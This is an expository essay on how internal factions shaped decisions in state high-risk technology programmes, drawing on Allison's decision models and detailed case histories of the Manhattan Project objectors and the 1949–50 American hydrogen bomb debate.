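# How internal factions shape decisions in state-run high-risk technology programmes

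## How state technology programmes reach decisions, and what a faction is

A state-run high-risk technology programme is a government effort to develop technology that could do great harm if people used it, stole it or lost control of it. Nuclear and biological weapons are the usual examples. Power reactors and missile defences also count, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may in time. Scientists, officers, managers and ministers inside these programmes often disagreed about whether to continue at all, and the result depended partly on which of them got their way. From outside, the decisions look like those of a whole country, as when the United States built the hydrogen bomb or the Soviet Union made weapons out of anthrax.

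A faction here means a group of people inside a programme or its government who act together over time to push its decisions in one direction. A physicist, a colonel and a senator can belong to the same faction, and members of the same committee can belong to opposing ones. A cautious group is a faction that wants a programme stopped, slowed, limited or more strictly checked. An expansionist group is a faction that wants it started, enlarged, sped up or freed from checks. These labels describe a position on one decision and are not meant as praise or blame. People can also change sides. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, supported their use in 1945 but opposed a crash effort to develop the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

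### The parts of a programme

Most programmes have the same parts. A political leader can start or end the work but has many other responsibilities. A funding body approves the money. In the United States this is Congress and its committees; in the Soviet Union, which had no independent legislature, party and planning bodies decided on money as well as policy. A managing agency hires people, awards contracts and is responsible for results. For American nuclear work between 1947 and 1975, this was the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body. Laboratories do the technical work, and their staff usually know the most about it. If there is a military customer, it writes the requirements and will own the weapon. An advisory committee of outside experts meets a few times a year and has prestige but no budget or authority to give orders.

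Laboratories and advisers rarely succeed without a sponsor, an official or body with money or authority that backs a faction. A sponsor may be a minister, a legislative committee or an armed service, for example.

Each part can also contain rivals, sometimes by design. The US Navy office that built the Polaris submarine missile had several teams work independently on the same key component. Bendor and Hammond (1992) show in *Rethinking Allison's Models* that if each of n independent teams has a probability p of finishing in time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For three teams with even odds, that chance is 87.5 per cent. Using several teams makes the agency more likely to succeed, but it also increases the number of people whose jobs depend on the programme continuing.

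### Three models of a government decision

The standard account of how such parts produce a decision comes from the political scientist Graham Allison. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), later expanded into the book *Essence of Decision*, Allison gave three separate explanations of the American blockade of Cuba in October 1962, which followed the discovery of Soviet nuclear missiles there.

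Model I treats the state as a single reasoning actor with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of each option's consequences. An analyst using this model explains an action by finding the goal that made it sensible. Most people think about foreign affairs this way without noticing that they are using a model.

In Model II the state is a collection of organisations following routines. Leaders choose among the things their organisations already know how to do, so what those organisations do today is the best predictor of what they will do tomorrow. By 7 December 1941 the American fleet commander at Pearl Harbor had received a war warning and word that Japanese embassies were destroying their codes, yet the Navy did almost exactly the same things that day as the day before. Under Model II, organisations also continue programmes after the costs exceed the benefits, because they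 have their own stake in the work.

In Model III, decisions result from bargaining among officials. Each official has some power and sees a different side of the problem, and the outcome may be one that nobody intended. Allison illustrates the three models with a chess game shown on a screen that displays only the moves. The moves could come from a single player, as a viewer would naturally assume, but they could also come from several organisations that each move their own pieces by routine, or from several players who bargain over every move.

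Morton Halperin, who served in the Pentagon and on the White House national security staff in the 1960s, gave the best-known account of where the players' opinions come from. *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (Halperin, Clapp and Kanter, 2006) separates an official's view of national security from the interests of the official's organisation and from domestic politics. The organisational interests centre on what Halperin called an organisation's essence, the dominant view among its members of what its mission is and which capabilities it needs. Allison gives the example of the US Air Force, where officers rise through years of service to the flying mission and mostly talk to others who have done the same, so their constant search for new manned bombers is predictable. When President Kennedy's first budget raised Air Force money by about 4 per cent but cut its share of the defence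 total, the service protested loudly.

Officials pursue their beliefs about what is right alongside their other interests, as Gelb and Halperin (1972) acknowledge in *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments*. The saying "where you stand depends on where you sit" refers to how an official's post shapes those beliefs, by determining what the official sees and what colleagues take for granted.

### The objection that leaders can overrule their officials

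Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, thought most of this misleading. A president appoints the main players, decides whom to listen to, and can dismiss anyone who persists in disagreeing. Officials also often take positions that do not match their department's interests. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, favoured diplomacy at the start of the missile crisis, and in the Vietnam debates of 1966 and 1967 the Secretary of Defense again argued for diplomacy while the Secretary of State defended the military. Krasner also had the moral worry that if bureaucracies make the decisions, voters have nobody to hold responsible.

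Some of Allison's evidence is weaker than it first appears. He blamed a ten-day delay in a spy-plane flight over Cuba on a quarrel between the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Air Force over who would fly it. Krasner pointed out that an attempt on the fifth day failed because the engine flamed out, and that bad weather then delayed the next attempt. The quarrel can therefore explain about half the delay.

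Bendor and Hammond ask why a president would bargain with people he can dismiss. They find that he might have to if his subordinates have political support elsewhere, typically in Congress, or if they know things he does not. In the second case, a leader who is unaware of his ignorance will become suspicious if subordinates start bargaining with him, so they do better to quietly influence which problems he hears about, what advice reaches him and how his orders are carried out.

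This seems the most useful correction to Allison for technology, because both conditions are common there. Laboratories know more than ministers do, and large weapons programmes have supporters in the legislature. Krasner also concedes more than the article's tone suggests. He accepts that agencies may set policy when the president is not paying attention, and that Allison is more convincing on how governments carry out decisions than on how they make them.

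Advisers appear to influence decisions even when the leader is in the room. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) collected records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, coded the decisions by hand, and used biographies to estimate how inclined each of 1,134 participants was to favour force. Groups with more hawkish advisers were associated with more conflictual decisions, even after allowing for the president's own leanings. This is evidence against the idea that advisers merely echo the person who appointed them. It only partly supports Halperin, because Jost and colleagues attribute the effect to the advisers' personal dispositions and explicitly not to their offices. The evidence is also observational, and because it concerns the use of force, it may not apply to laboratories.

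Malis and Thrall (2025) offer a way to reconcile the two camps in *Diplomatic Capacity and International Cooperation*. They argue that officials have more influence when leaders find it harder to monitor them, for instance because domestic politics takes up the leaders' time. If that is right, officials in technical programmes should have unusual freedom, since checking a laboratory's work takes expertise as well as time.

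### Where a faction can win

The formal decision at the top is one step in a long process, and a faction can get its way before or after it. Five points in that process recur across programmes.

Someone first has to frame the question. Agenda control is the power to decide which options go forward, in what order and by what date. One familiar trick, which Allison described in the book, is to offer a single real option between two extremes that nobody would pick. The organisation chart can also influence the decision without any such trick, because it determines who compares which options. Bendor and Hammond liken this to the order of votes in a legislature, which can change what passes.

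Then someone supplies the technical estimate. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and several advisers were drawn to a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force instead produced a plan for up to five hundred sorties against many kinds of target, and its commander told the president that even a surgical strike could not be guaranteed to be more than 90 per cent effective. The planners had classed the missiles as mobile. Civilian experts found in the second week that moving one took six days, but Kennedy had already chosen the blockade. Their review was close to an independent assessment, which is meant to be a technical judgement by people whose budget and careers do not depend on the programme they judge. A better estimate probably would not have changed the choice. Krasner notes that Kennedy already distrusted military estimates and disliked the resemblance between a surprise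 attack and Pearl Harbor.

A third point is that some people act as gatekeepers, controlling which information and people reach the final decision-maker. Before the Bay of Pigs landing of 1961, a failed invasion of Cuba by CIA-trained exiles, two senior CIA officials persuaded President Kennedy that the plan was too sensitive to show to most experts in the State Department or even the CIA. They took their papers away after each briefing. They also assured Kennedy that if the landing failed, the exiles could escape to the mountains and fight on as guerrillas. According to Gelb and Halperin, fewer than a third of the men had guerrilla training, and an almost impassable swamp lay between the beach and the mountains.

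Secrecy rules can have the same effect even when nobody intends it. Under compartmentation, each person learns only what their task requires, which protects against spies but also keeps people from checking one another. In *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises*, Jost studied crises from 1949 to 2012 and found that barriers between agencies weakened the evaluation of information and encouraged agencies to slant it. Leaders may knowingly accept these problems. In *Bureaucracies at War*, Jost (2024) argues that the institutions that inform a leader best also give officials the means to punish that leader.

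The fourth point is the annual budget. As Allison observed, agencies usually start from last year's figure and adjust it slightly. A small first appropriation therefore helps an expansionist group more than its size suggests, while a cautious group that wins an argument one year may have to win it again the next.

Last, somebody has to carry out the order. Kennedy told the Navy to draw the blockade line closer to Cuba to give the Soviet leadership more time to think. Allison inferred from the position of the first boarding that the ships had not moved as ordered, though he granted that his reconstruction was partly speculative. When a leader orders a weapons programme closed, the people who run it have to carry out the order, and the leader may have even less evidence of whether they did.

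### Disputes over values, facts and turf

People dispute values when they want different things, facts when they disagree about what is true or what will work, and turf when they fight over who controls the work. One dispute often involves all three. The hydrogen bomb debate was about whether such a weapon should exist, whether anyone knew how to build it, and, before long, which laboratory would build it.

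Bendor and Hammond fault Allison for failing to separate values from facts. Following an older analysis by James Thompson and Arthur Tuden, they expect people who share goals but disagree on facts to try persuasion first, since people won't trade away a point they think they can prove. People who agree on the facts but want different things have to bargain. A test or an independent assessment can therefore settle whether a device works, but not whether a country ought to have it. Warner Schilling's study of the 1950 defence budget suggests that reorganisation, the obvious remedy for turf disputes, mostly moves them to another office, where the political conditions may favour a different side.

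Real disputes are hard to sort this way because officials have reasons to disguise their motives. Gelb and Halperin's half-joking rules for bureaucrats include saying whatever will convince, even if they don't believe it, and never mentioning domestic politics when discussing war and peace. A scientist with a moral objection may argue about cost because people are more likely to listen. A memorandum is therefore good evidence of which argument its author expected to work, but weaker evidence of the author's motives.

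### The seven cases

The cases below were chosen because they are fairly well documented for such secret work and their outcomes vary, so they are not a random sample.

| Case | What the factions fought over | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944–45 | Whether to use the atomic bomb on Japanese cities without a prior demonstration | The objectors lost |
| American hydrogen bomb, 1949–54 | Whether to develop it at high priority | President Truman went ahead against the advisory committee's advice |
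| Reactor safety, 1965–75 | How strictly to test and regulate emergency cooling | The cautious group lost inside the agency, then gained ground through public hearings |
| American biological weapons, 1969–70 | Whether to keep an offensive programme | President Nixon ended it |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1971–92 | Whether to obey the treaty banning them | The programme grew in secret for most of two decades |
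| Missile defence, 1980s | Whether the X-ray laser worked as its promoters said, and whether Moscow should match the American effort | American critics lost the early rounds; the Soviet leadership declined to match the effort in full |
| Advanced AI in the US government, 2025–26 | How fast to build and adopt it, and under what checks | Undecided |

In the last case, a frontier model means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A state-led AI project means an effort to build the most advanced AI under a government's direction, whether an agency or companies under government control run it.

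Seven cases can show that something is possible and in what order it happened. They can also refute a sweeping claim, as when one overruled committee disproves the idea that expert advice always prevails. They cannot show how often cautious groups win. They also cannot cleanly separate causes, because the cases differ in leader, decade, technology and political system all at once, so there are more possible explanations than cases.

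The cases are not fully independent either. The Atomic Energy Commission inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories and many of its people, so the first three cases share a good deal of history. Five of the seven are wholly American. The need for documents also probably biases the sample against cautious groups, because a dangerous programme that officials quietly talked each other out of starting will have left few records.

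## The Manhattan Project, 1944–45: objectors without access to the President

The Manhattan Project was the wartime American effort, with British help, to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves ran it for the US Army from September 1942 and answered to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. In the last months of the war with Japan, some of its scientists, most of them in Chicago, tried and failed to stop the Army from dropping the bomb on a city without warning. Groves kept their best-known document from President Truman, but this explains less of their failure than people commonly assume.

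### Who could object, and to whom

The rule that scientists should stay out of policy existed before Groves took command. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), which studies the project as a precedent for technologies such as AI, traces the rule to a 1941 conversation between President Roosevelt and Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research. Bush told Roosevelt that British scientists advised their government on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt decided not to do the same and gave nuclear policy to a small political committee. Bush then told the atomic scientists not to discuss policy.

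Groves added strict compartmentation. Oppenheimer and others resisted, and according to Truthout's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* they won considerable openness inside Oppenheimer's own laboratory at Los Alamos. A worried scientist elsewhere could speak to the head of the laboratory and hope that he passed the message up. Going around that channel was risky. Groves already had surveillance on Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had helped start the effort in 1939. On 4 July 1945, while Szilard was collecting signatures, Groves wrote to Churchill's science adviser to seek evidence against Szilard.

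Most of the dissent came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. By 1945 it had completed its main task, which was to prove that a chain reaction and plutonium production would work. Its staff had time for second thoughts, away from the sites still rushing to finish the weapon (Arms Control Wonk, 2011).

### A race that had already ended

Fear of a German bomb delayed most objections. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found that virtually no scientist challenged the bomb's development before Germany's defeat in May 1945, and that few opposed using it on Japan even then. No one at Los Alamos expressed moral doubts about the early work on a hydrogen bomb either.

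Fear of a German bomb lasted longer than the evidence for one. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge at Chicago, warned Vannevar Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had no intelligence to support this. At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take too much effort and kept to modest reactor research.

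The historian Alex Wellerstein, on the blog Nuclear Secrecy, has traced how slowly it became known that Germany was not close to a bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress, and had told the Americans. Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this conclusion as final while real doubts remained. In February Stimson told a few members of Congress that the country was probably in a race; by June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of the Allied mission searching captured German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the spring of 1945, when the Allies held the German scientists and materials.

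Historians dispute how early the Allies could have known. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) dates the telling evidence to the summer of 1942, when a source at a Norwegian plant told the British that its heavy water, a material used in reactors, was going to only two addresses in Germany. The shipments suggest a small research effort but could not rule out a bomb, because a uranium bomb needs no heavy water. Wellerstein thinks Rainer Karlsch's documents show that Goudsmit's mission missed things, though he is not persuaded by Karlsch's thesis about the German programme.

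Ord defends the decision to race, given what people knew at the time. German nuclear work had early political backing, and Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb, so it had the industrial capacity. He finds it harder to explain why the Allies spied so little on the German project before the 1944 landings in France. Einstein, who had signed the 1939 letter urging Roosevelt to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail. These judgements are compatible, because a good reason to start in 1941 did not justify continuing unchanged in late 1944. Nobody in charge seems to have reconsidered the decision.

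Secrecy made it harder for anyone lower down to reopen the decision. The Chicago scientists wrote in June 1945 that they had feared a German bomb until the last day of the European war, although Stimson had begun a year earlier to speak of the race as over. Better information might have led them to object sooner, but it probably would not have produced many resignations. Los Alamos scientists seem to have realised by the end of 1944 that Germany would not be the target, and only one of them left.

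Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist in the British team. *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985) describes his shock when Groves remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Once it was clear that Germany had no bomb, Rotblat saw no reason to stay, and he went home before Christmas. Security officers had compiled a thick dossier accusing him of spying. *Rotblat* (Pugwash History, 2009) recounts that he was not free to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure could not start an argument among them. Wellerstein notes that other motives may have contributed to his decision to leave.

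### The Interim Committee and the Franck Report

In early May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee, mainly to advise on atomic policy after the war. Its members were Stimson; his assistant, George Harrison; the science administrators Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton; Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard; William Clayton of the State Department; and James Byrnes, who represented Truman and became Secretary of State in July. Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Oppenheimer advised the committee as its scientific panel. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History suggests that Stimson's side created the panel partly to calm discontented scientists, though the protests it cites came later.

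*The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, includes the notes of the committee's 31 May meeting. Members agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant with many workers, closely surrounded by their houses. By the next day they had settled on an attack as soon as possible and without warning, and Stimson briefed Truman on 6 June.

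On 2 June Compton told the Chicago laboratory about these discussions, and the objectors organised only after that. So their first formal paper was an appeal against a recommendation the committee had already made.

A group of seven under James Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany, finished *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) on 11 June. Its argument rests mostly on the danger of an arms race. If nations could agree to control nuclear weapons, a surprise attack on Japan would ruin the trust that an agreement needed. The group therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. The United States might still use it on Japan afterwards if those nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. If control was impossible, the race would begin once the bomb was public, so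 the country should delay revealing it and lengthen its lead. The group guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

The group did not resolve the conflict between the hopeful half of its argument, which supports showing the bomb to the world, and the pessimistic half, which supports hiding it. An official convinced by both would still not have known what to do in July. A military censor later inked out one sentence of the report and softened another, which had said that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone".

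Compton forwarded the Franck Report to Stimson on 12 June with a letter that raised doubts about it but urged him to study it. It is uncertain whether Stimson read it, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) notes, and Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted it, later spoke of a "soundproof wall". But Harrison summarised its main arguments for Stimson on 26 June.

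### The panel's reply, Bard and the petition

The committee had meanwhile asked its scientific panel whether any harmless demonstration could bring about a surrender. The panel's four members replied to Stimson on 16 June in the two-page *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). They acknowledged that scientists disagreed, but said they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." They also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before it was used.

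In their last paragraph, the panel's four members said they had no special competence in political, social or military problems. They could speak with authority on whether the bomb would explode, but they gave the committee an opinion on whether a demonstration would make the Japanese government surrender, which is a political and military problem. Their assessment was also not independent, since all four were leaders of the project. On 21 June the committee reaffirmed its recommendation.

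One member, Bard, then dissented in a memorandum of 27 June, asking for a preliminary warning to Japan so that the United States would keep its standing as a "great humanitarian nation". Harrison passed the memorandum to Stimson the next day. Historians disagree about whether Bard also made his case to Truman. Gar Alperovitz cites evidence of a meeting, but Barton Bernstein notes that Bard later denied it and that the White House appointment logs support the denial.

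Szilard had been trying to reach Truman since the spring but got only as far as Byrnes. By Szilard's account, which Ord quotes, Byrnes said Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Szilard therefore drafted a petition, dated 3 July, asking Truman to rule out atomic attacks in the present phase of the war. At Chicago, 59 people signed it. Szilard then softened the text in the hope of wider support. The final version, dated 17 July, was signed by 70 people, including Szilard. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked that the country not use the bomb unless it had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

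Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves held it until August, when an assistant of Stimson's filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it. The museum adds that Stimson was still in Europe, but he cannot have been there all month, because his diary, reproduced in Ptak (2008), records him discussing another paper with Groves and Harrison in Washington on 1 August. Ord writes that the petition went through Byrnes, but the museum's account seems more reliable because it names each person who handled it. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate the petition. Officials later sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them left the project, which looks like preparation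 for reprisals.

### What the Chicago scientists wanted

Compton also had Farrington Daniels, a director at the Chicago laboratory, poll its scientists in July. Each voter chose one of five options and put its number in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff he had approached. His memorandum gives the date of the vote as Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday. Ptak places the vote before the first bomb test on 16 July, so Thursday 12 July is more likely.

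| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
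| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

Option 2, a "military demonstration in Japan", is ambiguous. It could mean an explosion over empty land or water, or the destruction of a military target and the people in it. On the second reading, someone could say that Hiroshima was the demonstration and that Japan had three days to surrender before Nagasaki.

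Both sides could therefore claim the result. Gizmodo's *Take the same ethics poll* reports that 87 per cent chose options 1 to 3, which all allow the bomb's eventual use on Japan. Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest* reads the poll as 83 per cent support for options 2 to 4, which all include some kind of demonstration. The votes at the two ends are clearer, with only 23 people choosing the most effective military use straight away and only 19 wanting to keep the bomb out of the war altogether.

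### Blocked access or a real majority

Access does not seem to have been decisive, since objectors who got through fared no better. Oswald Brewster, an engineer with a contractor that worked on uranium separation, sent a 3,000-word letter through Army channels on 24 May. *The Amazing Saga of Manhattan Project Engineer* recounts that Stimson urged General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, to read it before the meeting of 31 May and afterwards took it to Truman. The minutes of that meeting do not mention the letter. Bard was a member of the committee but changed nothing. The physicist Niels Bohr reached Roosevelt in 1944 and, in Ord's account, persuaded him that the Allies should tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, but Churchill refused.

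The second explanation is better supported, because a majority of those consulted did favour use. Only one committee member is known to have dissented, and the panel gave a joint answer. But Stimson had chosen whom to ask. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that on 1 June the committee heard from executives of four companies working on the project. The Chicago objectors, however, had to go through Compton. A wider consultation would probably have found most Chicago scientists in favour of some step before full use, but it would not have found a majority for giving up the bomb.

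Both explanations also assume that the decision was still open. Groves had written in April that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". The historian Robert Norris describes Truman's decision as one not to override existing plans, and Bernstein largely agrees, while Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think Truman made a real choice. If Norris is right, the objectors needed a sponsor powerful enough to halt an operation already under way, and they never had one. The lack of such a sponsor seems to explain more about the outcome than the fate of the petition does.

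Access may have mattered more for what Truman understood. His first full briefing, on 25 April, lasted no more than 45 minutes, and Groves recalled him complaining that he disliked reading papers. On 25 July Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one" and that women and children would be spared. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, thinks this was an honest mistake, though he says most scholars disagree. Bernstein and Richard Frank allow that Truman may have been deceiving himself. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. If Wellerstein is right, a plain description of the target might have moved Truman more than a forecast of an arms race. Stimson, who had discussed the targets with him at Potsdam on 24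 July, could have given him that description.

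## The American hydrogen bomb, 1949–54: an advisory committee overruled

The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had the official standing that the Chicago objectors of 1945 lacked. They sat on the General Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose technical advice the Atomic Energy Commission almost always followed. In October 1949 all eight members present refused to back a crash programme. Three months later President Truman ordered the work to continue, and two of the eight, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, later helped with it.

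An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb also fuses light ones, chiefly deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Physicists had discussed such a weapon since 1942 and called it the Super. Deuterium was cheap and designers could keep adding more of it, so only the need to deliver the weapon limited its power. But few people worked on it. Edward Teller, its most persistent advocate, later counted three senior physicists who worked on the project between 1947 and 1949, for a combined eleven months.

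On 3 September 1949 an American Air Force plane flying east of Kamchatka collected a radioactive air sample. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* (2009), a panel under Vannevar Bush concluded that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in late August. Los Alamos had assumed in its planning that the Soviets would not test one before 1952.

Galison and Bernstein show that the push for the Super that followed came more from scientists and their political allies than from the armed forces. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, asked his colleagues for an effort on the wartime scale. He also took his memorandum to Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and had it passed to Truman. Five days later Ernest Lawrence, head of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, and his colleague Luis Alvarez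 lunched with McMahon and warned that the Soviets might be ahead. They inferred this from the expertise of one Soviet physicist, Pyotr Kapitsa, and from the argument that a country behind in ordinary atomic bombs had every reason to skip to the next kind. Arthur Compton had reasoned similarly in 1942 when he warned of a German lead.

### The October report

The advisory committee met from 28 to 30 October, and some members changed their minds over the weekend. Oppenheimer, the chairman, had written on 21 October that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon. On the Saturday David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, noted in his diary that Rabi was in favour and that Fermi thought the country had to explore it. James Conant, the president of Harvard, was flatly against it on moral grounds. By Sunday no member would support the weapon, and Lilienthal told Conant afterwards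 that without him the committee might well have backed it.

The members supported work on other nuclear weapons. The General Advisory Committee (1949) began by asking for studies of how to produce more fissionable material and for more work on atomic bombs for battlefield use. It also strongly favoured the "booster", an atomic bomb with a little fusion fuel added, if the tests planned for 1951 went well.

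The members pointed out that only building and exploding a Super could show whether a design worked, and that this might take many tests. They still gave a determined and inventive effort a "better than even chance" of success within five years, so they were advising against a weapon they expected to work. They estimated that its explosive effect would be some hundreds of times that of existing bombs, and said that its use would carry the policy of exterminating civilians much further than the atomic bomb had.

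All eight committee members hoped that the country could avoid developing the weapon, and all thought it wrong to commit to an all-out effort then. They disagreed about what the country should promise. Conant, Oppenheimer, Lee DuBridge, Hartley Rowe, Cyril Smith and Oliver Buckley signed a majority annex which held that "a super bomb should never be produced". The six wrote that an American Super would not deter the Soviets from building their own, and that if the Soviets did build one, the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals.

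Fermi and Rabi used harsher language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but made a more conditional proposal. They wanted the President to tell the world that the United States thought it wrong to begin such a programme, and to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because existing instruments would very probably detect any test.

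Galison and Bernstein find serious gaps in both annexes. The majority thought that the United States could safely renounce the Super whatever the Soviets did. Fermi and Rabi's condition implied that the United States would need the weapon if the Soviets went ahead, but they did not explain why. None of the eight explained why they now wanted to renounce the Super after accepting slow work on it since 1947. This confused officials who might have listened. Robert LeBaron, who handled the Pentagon's dealings with the commission, could not understand the fuss about speeding up an existing programme.

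The committee also doubted that the weapon was good value. In December DuBridge, the president of Caltech, compared it with atomic bombs. The area that a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful destroys 1,000^(2/3) = 100 times the area. For any realistic target, though, he thought thirty atomic bombs would do as well. One Super would use the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, plus tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. Making the tritium would take reactor time that could produce the material for another four. Each Super would therefore do the work of thirty atomic bombs but take the place of eight. After allowing for other costs, DuBridge estimated that the Super would destroy only two or three times as much area for the same cost.

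McMahon used similar arithmetic to attack the moral argument. He wrote to Truman in November that if 143 atomic bombs could devastate the same 1,000 square miles as one Super, he saw no ethical difference between them. DuBridge replied, without disputing the comparison, that a country in a bad moral position had no reason to make it worse. The committee, whose report against the Super also asked for more atomic bombs, never found a better answer.

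### From the commission to the White House

The five commissioners split three to two on 9 November, with Lilienthal, Henry Smyth and Sumner Pike opposing the Super and Strauss and Gordon Dean supporting it. Strauss asked Smyth in writing whether the Soviets could build a Super and whether it was reasonable to assume that they might try. Smyth answered yes to both. Strauss's third question was whether the United States could then afford not to have one. Smyth wrote, "I don't know," and asked in return whether the country could afford the international situation that it had helped to create.

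Lilienthal saw no hope of agreement and took the dispute to the Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, and to Truman. Truman then asked Acheson, Lilienthal and the Secretary of Defense, Louis Johnson, to advise him. Johnson wanted the bomb and Lilienthal did not, so Acheson had the deciding voice. The three met only twice, because Acheson found the first meeting so bitter that he preferred to talk to the other two separately.

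Meanwhile, the bomb's supporters pressed their case. McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word brief and later passed on a threat from a Democratic member of his committee to raise the matter on the floor of Congress. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in a paper of 13 January that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. They estimated that developing one and finding out whether it worked would cost $100 million to $200 million. They also denied any intention of destroying cities as an end in itself. Johnson sent this paper directly to Truman. By 19 January Truman had told Acheson that it made good sense, and he had largely made up his mind before his own committee reported.

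The advisory committee's members, by contrast, had gone home. Rabi later regretted this, and complained that the bomb's supporters had broken the rules by lobbying. The supporters had some excuse, since Oppenheimer was lobbying too and had official channels that they lacked. Oppenheimer saw Acheson, who afterwards asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'". After that conversation Oppenheimer gave up his plan to appeal to the President in person.

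Acheson's question was a fair objection to the majority annex, but not to Fermi and Rabi's proposal, which did not rely on example alone. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, made this point the centre of a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. The proposal was close to what was later called a test ban. It needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, only the methods that had just detected the Soviet atomic test, and it would have allowed theoretical work to continue. Bundy found no record that anyone asked the two physicists to elaborate, and no sign that Acheson studied the idea. Truman never saw it as an option, and chose between going ahead and holding back unilaterally.

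Bundy attributes this partly to secrecy and partly to the staff work. George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, never knew how many atomic bombs his country had. Truman's naval aide had suggested that the three advisers consult people such as Oppenheimer, Conant and Kennan, but the staff who served were less eminent and kept to their own agencies' concerns. Bundy suspects that someone wanted a more controllable process, but he offers no direct evidence. The opponents also contributed to the omission. Oppenheimer warned Kennan that any arms-control plan looser than the failed American proposal of 1946 would cause too much dissent to be approved in time.

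By late January the opposition was shrinking. Smyth hinted to McMahon's committee that he might support the bomb, and Pike said he did not know what his own views were. On 31 January the three advisers agreed on a recommendation to proceed, Lilienthal reluctantly, and took it to Truman in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably had the story from Acheson, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" When they all nodded, he said that in that case there was no choice.

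Galison and Bernstein call the outcome virtually inevitable, given Truman's inclinations, his trust in Acheson and his worries about Congress. This seems right for the choice he was offered, but less clear for the test ban. A poll taken around the time of the announcement found 73 per cent for building the bomb and 18 per cent against, but about half of those asked preferred to try for an agreement with Moscow first.

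### How little the order decided

In a 1961 article subtitled *How to Decide Without Actually Choosing*, the political scientist Warner Schilling argued that the most telling feature of Truman's order was how little it settled, and that Truman had taken the step that closed off the fewest later options. The President told the commission to find out whether a hydrogen bomb would work, left the scale and pace of the effort for later, and set up a broad review of foreign and military policy. Divided advisers could accept such an order more easily, but it left their disagreements unresolved. The government had still not decided what the weapon was for or how many atomic bombs it would give up to get it.

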